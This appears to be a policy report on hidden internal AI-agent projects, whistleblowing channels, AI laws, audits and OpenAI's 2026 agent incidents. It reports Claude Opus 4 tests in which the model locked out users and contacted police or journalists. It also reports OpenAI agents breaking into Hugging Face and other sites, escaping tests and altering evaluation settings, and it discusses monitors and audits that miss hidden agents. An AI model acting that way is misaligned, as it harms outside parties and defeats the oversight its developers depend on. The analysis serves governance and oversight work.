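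Their argument concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a hidden project. If a project that once needed 200 people now needs three people and several hundred agents, the model's estimate of the chance of exposure within two years falls from 82% to 6%. The real chance could fall further, because an executive who needs only three people can pick the most loyal.

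The number of witnesses may not fall so far. The three people still need computing power, permissions and money, and the employees who supply these can notice something. In the model, N should therefore include everyone who knows enough to report the project, not only those who work on it. Agents also leave transcripts, whereas human conspirators can talk without leaving a record. But an administrator who sees only a request for more chips knows much less than an engineer who builds the system, and may have nothing definite to report. The company can help by letting all staff check whether a project's code number is on the register, without showing them what the project is for.

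### Whether agents should report wrongdoing themselves

If agents replace the people who might have objected to a hidden project, one response is to give the agents a way to object. An agent working on the project may have read every file in it, and it has no salary or career to lose by objecting.

In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its Claude Opus 4 model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When given suitable tools and told to act boldly, the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police. Researchers have since built WhistleBench, a set of tests that measures how often models try to pass on information without a user's permission.

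Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that agents should be able to report the companies that make them, but only under rules. They propose three levels of authorised channel: the company's compliance staff, an independent auditor and a regulator. An agent would normally start with compliance staff, and could go higher if the matter was urgent or the staff failed to act. Its report would count as protected whistleblowing only if the agent had legitimate access to the information, alleged serious wrongdoing by the company, and made a coherent claim that reliable evidence did not contradict. Anything it sent outside these rules would be an unauthorised disclosure.

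These rules would work badly against a chief executive who controls both the compliance staff and the logs. The first report would go to the executive's subordinates, and falsified logs could make a true claim fail the evidence test. A board committee would be a better first recipient for reports of suspected concealment.

False reports are a more general problem. An agent often sees only part of a situation and may mistake an authorised security test for a crime. Anthropic's researchers could not always tell real attacks from tests when they studied customers' agents. Anthropic's internal agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, according to the figures cited earlier. One mistaken report per million would give investigators 50 to 100 false accusations every week, some naming innocent employees. Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that attackers could exploit a reporting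 channel to extract secrets, and that nobody has settled who is liable for a wrongful report.

Another objection is that an agent willing to act against its users on its own judgement is harder to control. A developer that wants people to be able to correct its models has reason not to train them to contact the police. This objection is strong against letting agents email outsiders, but much weaker against letting them add a note to an internal queue that a person reads before anything happens.

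The most serious limitation of relying on agents to report a hidden project is that whoever runs the project can usually write their instructions, and someone with access to the weights can retrain them not to report. Agents are therefore more likely to expose a team hiding work from management than a chief executive hiding it from the board. A company could make tampering harder by building the reporting instruction into every approved model and checking the hashes of the model files, but it should not count on agents to replace human witnesses.

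### What makes people willing to report

Employees have good reason to keep quiet. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee who exposed a fraud, that person alleged the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. In 45% of all the cases employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Many of those who did said they wouldn't do it again.

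Formal reporting channels seem to help. According to ACFE, organisations with one discovered fraud after a median of 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 for those without. The organisations with a channel may also have had better auditors and more careful managers, so the channel probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

People who don't use a formal channel most often tell their direct supervisor, who received 32% of such reports in ACFE's survey. This is a poor route for reporting a hidden project, because the supervisor may be running it. Volkswagen's engineers took their objections to the supervisors who had ordered the cheating. An employee also can't assume that a report to management will reach the board. In ACFE's cases, only 25% of organisations alerted the board after discovering the fraud, though many of those frauds may have been too small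 to interest directors.

Reports of hidden projects should therefore go straight to the board committee's own staff, and no executive should be able to read or filter them. Directors should also meet regularly with safety researchers and infrastructure engineers without managers in the room. OpenAI's old board had no such arrangement, and one of its directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India only through an employee's passing remark.

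Anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. If five people know about a project and one of them reports a detail that only two had heard, leaving out the name does little to protect the reporter. Committee staff can reduce the risk by looking for the same information in records before they question anybody. If someone reports that an agent is running experiments at night, the committee staff can request a month of scheduler logs for twenty projects, including the reported one. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest replacing the reporter's name with a pseudonym and keeping the real name in a vault that logs every access. They designed this for AI agents, but it would work just as well for people. The channel should also let investigators ask an anonymous reporter questions, since a first message rarely contains enough to act on.

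To protect employees who report hidden work, the committee's staff could also ask everyone with access to training systems, twice a year, whether anyone had told them to keep work from safety staff, auditors or directors. Answering a routine question attracts less attention than starting a complaint. Employees who had been told to hide work but preferred to say nothing would have to lie.

Financial rewards can offset some of the risk of reporting. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The employees who won such cases received $46.7 million on average. In a 2010 summary of the study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales recommended extending rewards to corporate fraud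 more widely and said that, judging by healthcare, this need not lead to many frivolous suits.

A hidden agent project may not defraud anyone, so there may be no recovered money to share with the person who reports it. A company could offer its own reward for reporting an undeclared project, but only if directors controlled the payment. It would also have to refuse rewards to people who concealed a project in order to report it later.

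### Agreements that keep staff quiet

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, unless they have signed away the right. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries.

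Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, in which case the chief executive did not know about a rule that could silence former staff. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company. In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could also deter staff from talking to regulators.

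An agreement like this can help hide a project even if the company never enforces it, because people who fear losing their savings are unlikely to risk breaking it. Directors should read the standard employment and exit agreements themselves, and have the committee's staff, not management, interview departing researchers.

A few weeks after the Vox report, current and former employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

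OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic's safety policy of the same month promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally receives such reports. Anthropic also promised not to use agreements that would stop people raising safety concerns. But the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. Outsiders can't check whether an unpublished policy lets staff report concerns without going through the chief executive.

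### Whom the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, points out that a company can act dangerously without breaking any law, for example by releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy. The report also raises the question of whether protection should extend to contractors.

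California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes the first gap. It bars developers from retaliating against employees, or using contracts to silence them, if the employees reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that the developer has violated SB 53. Because the law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, failing to follow one counts as a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, though they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

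That last provision is well suited to a project that a chief executive is hiding, but the law lets only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents use it. The first person to notice a hidden project may be an engineer who assigns chips, an accountant who pays a cloud provider's bill or a contractor who writes training tasks, and none of them clearly qualifies. An undeclared project may also be neither catastrophic nor a violation of the law, in which case SB 53 would not protect even a safety researcher who reported it. A company can fill both gaps by promising the same protection to everyone who works for it, for any report of an undeclared or misdescribed project.

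New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Kwon and Casper. A 2019 EU directive requires organisations to have internal channels for reporting breaches of EU law, and member states to provide external ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that the EU's AI Act builds on this directive and gives people the right to complain to a market surveillance authority.

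A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would be broader than California's law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed it. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Employers could not make people waive these rights.

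Legal protection may change behaviour less than its supporters hope. A lawsuit that wins someone's job back after three years gives them little reason to risk losing it. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave employees of listed companies new protection, and found no evidence that it led more of them to come forward. Their data ended only two years after the Act passed, which may have been too soon to see an effect.

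### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, said they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI initially said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026).

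The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They said they feared the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found clear policy violations and a "breach of trust", but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

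Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

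Wang's account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune commentary by Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026). She said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and are arguing for outside regulation, so they are not neutral. They point out that Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea" less than three weeks before the dismissals. They accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so.

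The public evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and may be unable to without revealing the information it wants to protect. The researchers have given favourable accounts of their own conduct, though with specifics that the company could contradict. None of the three is reported to have exposed a hidden project.

The case may discourage other employees who notice an undeclared agent from telling an outside evaluator, since they now know that OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says that talking to an evaluator was his job. SB 53 would offer them little reassurance, because it protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR.

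OpenAI's independent directors could examine the investigation file and tell staff whether they agreed with its findings, even if they kept the details confidential. At any developer, a board committee should review a proposal to dismiss a safety researcher before the dismissal takes effect, unless there is an urgent security risk. The company should also give the employees who deal with its evaluators written rules on what they may share, and name someone outside management who can settle doubtful cases the same day.

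## What regulators are entitled to know

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report on their most powerful models, so regulators don't always have to wait for an employee to come forward. The state laws expressly cover models that a company uses only in-house, and the EU law probably does too. None of these laws requires a company to list its internal agents.

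### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, though some duties begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

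The state laws share much of their wording. They apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any computing used to retrain them. Most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can comply by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

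| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Covered, but the law doesn't define "extensive" use | Covered on the same terms, if the model has a link to New York | Covered on the same terms as in California | Probably covered for the most powerful models, but disputed |
| What to report | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; critical safety incidents | The same, plus a registration statement | The same as New York, plus an outside audit report from 2028 | A safety framework and serious incidents; a detailed model report before a model goes on the market |
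| How soon | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The same as New York | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services; no outside audit | An office in the Department of Financial Services; no outside audit | The state emergency agency and attorney general; an outside auditor every year from 2028 | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and access to models |
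| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a large developer, $1 million is a small sum. Running the 800-chip agent described earlier for a month would cost slightly more, at $2 per chip-hour. An earlier version of California's bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

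The EU's maximum fine is much higher, at €600 million for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request. A company that left an agent off a list could therefore be liable even if everything on the list was true, but only if the Commission had requested the list.

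The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, or whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A lie about an agent that posed no such risk would break these laws only if it misrepresented the company's compliance with its safety framework.

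Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it. This wording is weak because a company that has not assessed an agent has nothing to summarise. The company might be violating its own framework, but the state would have to find that out another way. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal deployments a company should disclose.

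The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower than it sounds. The state laws list four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

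Finding a hidden project is therefore not a reportable incident in itself. The fourth kind covers deception by a model, but not an executive deceiving the board about a model. If an internal auditor discovered an undeclared agent running experiments, the company might not have to report it to the state.

Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies report. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the section of the law on frameworks, quarterly summaries and false statements. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, so it could compare a quarterly summary with the company's own records. The required audit doesn't cover the separate section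 on incident reporting, although the auditor would look at how the framework deals with incidents.

### The voluntary federal framework

The United States has no comparable federal law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

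Little is known about how the framework operates. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

Developers also signed a White House accord in late September. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Koch, Turner and Scorah report that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and they object that the companies would be policing themselves.

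The framework's 30 days count back from a release date, which an agent kept in-house never has. Unless the unpublished details cover such agents, the framework would give the government no access to them.

### Three gaps, tested on a research agent

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in the rules: unclear scope, assessments done at fixed times, and regulators' reliance on what companies tell them. They wrote before Illinois passed its law and before the European Commission could enforce the EU's.

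A hypothetical agent, used by a large developer to design and run training experiments, shows how much has changed. Its model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and has never left the company. The agent's only users are 40 researchers in San Francisco.

The model is large enough for California's law to cover it, but the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the company never has to publish a transparency report on it. The company's framework must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define. Kwon and Casper note that the phrase could refer to how long or how much people use the model, how closely it connects with other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. The developer could argue that 40 users are too few to count as extensive use, even if the agent runs day and night on thousands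 of chips.

Another clause narrows this gap. It requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from any internal use, and it doesn't include the word "extensively". The company can still argue that it didn't have to review the agent before using it, but its framework must address internal use either way.

A company could also avoid these laws through its choice of location or model size. New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If nobody works on the agent or runs it there, the company may not have to tell New York about it. Illinois puts a similar limit on its registration duty but does not explicitly limit its framework and audit duties in this way. If the model had taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, none of the three state laws would cover it, although it would be at five times the EU's threshold.

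Companies assess risk at fixed moments, so regulators may not learn promptly of later changes. If a company assesses an unreleased agent in January and in February lets it start training runs without approval, the February change triggers no report of its own. State law requires the company's framework to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but those disclosures are transparency reports, which only released models need. The state might learn of the change in the next quarterly summary, if the company has reassessed the risk by then.

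The EU Code deals with this better because it lists access to additional tools, and a model using more computing while it runs, as examples of changes that can require an updated model report. The company still judges whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, so small changes that add up remain a problem.

New York and Illinois will require developers to register. Kwon and Casper consider this a partial remedy for regulators' dependence on companies, because regulators will know which companies to watch. The registration statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but not its models. A company that files false information and fails to correct it faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

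A state might therefore receive only one line about the research agent, in a confidential summary. The summary would describe the company's conclusions without the test results behind them, and until Illinois's audits begin, nobody outside the company has a duty to compare the conclusions with the results.

If an executive hid the agent from the compliance staff, the staff would unknowingly leave it out of the summary. All three state laws excuse a false statement that was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A court would have to decide whether the executive's knowledge counted as the company's. If it did not, an executive who successfully deceived the staff would also protect the company from the penalty.

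Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies and the drawbacks of each. Lawmakers could base duties on what a system does, such as whether it does work the company relies on. This would clearly cover the research agent, but a regulator would need the company's help to know what the system does. A limit on the total computing an internal system uses would be easier to verify, but it would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. They also mention personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. This would suit hidden projects well, because under the current state laws the company pays the fine, not the executive who lied.

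New York may be able to act without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the new office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to require developers to report confidentially how many internal deployments they have, and the purpose and permissions of each. A developer might challenge such a rule in court as going beyond the Act. A company that already kept a project register could comply with little extra work.

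### The EU's research exemption

Whether the EU's rules apply to the research agent depends on how the AI Act treats research. The Act regulates general-purpose models once a company places them on the market, and a model that stays in-house is not placed on the market in the ordinary sense.

Under Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, a model also counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into the developer's own AI system and puts that system into service. Article 3's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use". There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. At 2 × 10^26 FLOP,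 the research agent's model is presumed to have systemic risk.

A developer could reply that the agent is part of its research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service.

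Kwon and Casper, drawing on a 2025 analysis by Matteo Pistillo, think this reply fails. They read Article 2(8) as describing work done before a system is deployed anywhere, even inside the company. A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. They would apply that exemption to a model built to study a safety problem, for example, but not to an agent that helps a company develop commercial models.

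Kwon and Casper's reading seems the better one for an agent that 40 people rely on every day. The exclusions end when a system goes into service, and a system that does daily work for its developer is in service in the ordinary sense. The argument is weaker for a model that researchers are still testing, and a company could keep calling an agent experimental long after people had come to depend on it. Recitals also help courts interpret EU law but do not bind them as articles do, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the boundaries are untested.

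Where a system is used could matter more than either exemption. The argument for coverage is that using a system inside the EU brings it under the Act. The researchers in this example are all in San Francisco, so the company could say it has put nothing into service in the EU.

If the Act does apply, it is unclear how much the Commission would learn. BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, confirms that signatories must send the AI Office a detailed model report before placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal systems regulators mainly see the company's general framework. That is hard to reconcile with their argument about Recital 97. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the company should have to submit a model report for it too. According to Charnock and colleagues, that report must describe how the company uses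 the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Commission would then be entitled to a description of the research agent's work.

### How OpenAI's agent incidents became public

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The public first heard about the breach from Hugging Face. According to Koch, Turner and Scorah, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role only afterwards and said that they had "slipped out of control". OpenAI later brought in METR to investigate.

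More incidents came out in September, again through other people. On 4 September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki. Citing that report, Koch, Turner and Scorah write that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The New York Times reported on 23 September that agents had breached an Australian Medicare site, and two days later that they had also attacked US government agency websites. According to a post by Representative Pat Ryan, cited in the commentary, OpenAI had refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked.

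Sam Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked," but he did not explain them. A company can have good reasons to wait, such as finding out what happened or giving a victim time to fix a weakness before others exploit it. These would justify telling the victim and the authorities privately first, but they are poor reasons to leave an incident for outside investigators to find.

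OpenAI may also have learned of some incidents late, because its safety monitoring did not yet cover all of its agents' internal work. Reporting deadlines are weak here because they depend on when the developer learns of an incident. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can start when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If a company doesn't monitor its agents, it can miss an incident entirely, and the deadline never starts.

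State law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Only California's law was in force. No death or injury has been reported, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The state could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but it would have to prove that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents were in an evaluation, but a hacking evaluation is not necessarily "designed to elicit" deception of the developer.

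The EU Code looks more demanding. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP. A break-in at another company seems to fit the second description. But in July the Commission had no power to enforce the rules, and the research exemption might apply to a model under test.

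These incidents show that a leading developer could know about serious misbehaviour by its agents for weeks without telling the public, but they don't show that OpenAI was hiding a project. The events were unintended, the agents were working on an evaluation the company had set up, and OpenAI did disclose what happened, though late. It isn't publicly clear what its directors knew or when.

They also show how much outsiders depended on the victims to find out what had happened. Hugging Face could announce the breach because the agents had entered its own platform, and the other attacks left traces on websites that OpenAI did not control. An event on 19 July had no outside victim, so nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered it. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed the settings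 of an evaluation.

### Lawsuits and investigations

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This claim concerns how OpenAI ran its agents, so the state could win without a court deciding how soon the company should have reported the attack. The suit may still reveal internal records showing who knew what, because each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other.

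The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

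The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which doesn't depend on how much computing went into a model or whether internal use is "extensive". If a developer knowingly and falsely told customers that it monitored all its agents, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive even if no AI law covered it. The FTC would find it harder to use this power against a company that had made no public claim about its internal agents.

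Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies have disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

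Some lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. Their argument is stronger here than it would be for the research agent, because an evaluation is plainly a form of testing. But Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and these agents reached real websites. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which may not cover an accidental escape. A formal investigation could produce the first official answer.

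Each of these authorities had strong powers to demand information, and the FTC's and California's predate the incidents. But they also needed a reason to use those powers and some idea of what to ask for, and they got both from public reports of the break-ins. They would have neither if a hidden project led to no public incident.

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which brought the company under securities law as well. A listed US company must file annual and quarterly reports that describe the main risks to its business. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify these reports, and either can be imprisoned for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false one. No state AI law carries a similar penalty for executives.

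The listing has already led to a disclosure about internal AI use. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated research progress. It said this judgement was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Investors who bought shares in the offering could sue if a material statement in the filing was false or misleading.

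Such a lawsuit could cost far more than a state fine. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. If a concealed fact later pushed the price 1% below the offer price, the buyers' losses would be about $810 million. The shares stood about 45% above the offer price in early December, and at that price those buyers would have no loss to claim.

Securities law protects investors, though, and a fact is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. An undeclared agent that costs $1 million a month to run is trivial to a company worth more than $1 trillion, unless investors would expect it to lead to a scandal, a lawsuit or a ban. A single project at Google DeepMind or Meta's AI laboratory, which have belonged to listed companies for years, is even smaller relative to the parent company's total business.

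In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over an omission unless it made something the company said misleading. A company that has never described its internal agents to investors may therefore be safer from such suits than one that claims to keep a complete register and leaves an agent off it.

The chief financial officer's certification could be the most useful part of these rules for an overseer. It covers the company's controls over financial reporting, and computing is one of an AI developer's largest expenses. If auditors can't explain $4 million of chip time in a month, the sum may be too small to mislead investors, but the officer who must sign the accounts has a personal reason to ask what the money bought.

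## What outside auditors can establish

Illinois won't require outside audits of large AI developers until 2028, but several developers have already voluntarily given outside evaluators access. An outsider has no career at the company to protect and can tell directors things employees might not dare to say. But outsiders usually see only what the company shows them, so a clean result may be poor evidence that the company has no hidden projects.

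### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for judging how much an audit of an AI developer can rule out, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the audit can rule out about hidden work | Feasibility in January 2026 |
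|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on the company's information | Some false claims about that system, but nothing about others | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and assesses risks across the company | Some false descriptions of declared projects, but not undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
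| AAL-3 | Assesses the full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Major undisclosed training runs, if compute accounting is adequate | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods meant to withstand deliberate deception | Any deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

A director who commissions an AAL-2 audit could learn a lot about whether declared projects match their descriptions, but the audit would be almost no evidence that the company had declared all its projects.

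AAL-3 depends on matching the company's chip use to its declared projects. Even a successful AAL-3 audit could miss a hidden agent, because a team can build one from an approved model without a major training run. Whether AAL-4 would cover that agent depends on what counts as serious. If auditors judge seriousness by computing use, they would miss a small agent that can rewrite training code.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing allocation, governance records and the inner workings of models, and to interview staff, in as much depth as the level of assurance requires. They expect higher levels to cost more, though automation may reduce some of the costs.

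As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published an audit with a stated level on the scale. The nearest equivalents are reviews by METR, the independent evaluator, which don't appear to use the scale even though three METR staff co-wrote it.

### METR's reviews at Anthropic

METR began by checking reports that Anthropic had written about its own risks. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR drew its evidence from company documents, written answers and staff interviews. It acknowledged that these methods would not have been reliable if the developer had tried to game the review.

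Later reviews varied in depth. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report using only the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let the reviewers publish it without redactions.

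These reviewers judged Anthropic's arguments about its models. They could find flaws in an argument, as METR did in May, but they would have had little reason to ask about a model if Anthropic had left it out of its report.

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. That is a little over half a year's work for one person, and the company was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at once.

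METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Since October 2025, scores on the company's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

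Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report showed that the company was less certain in private about how much AI had sped up its research. The public version said the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

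METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

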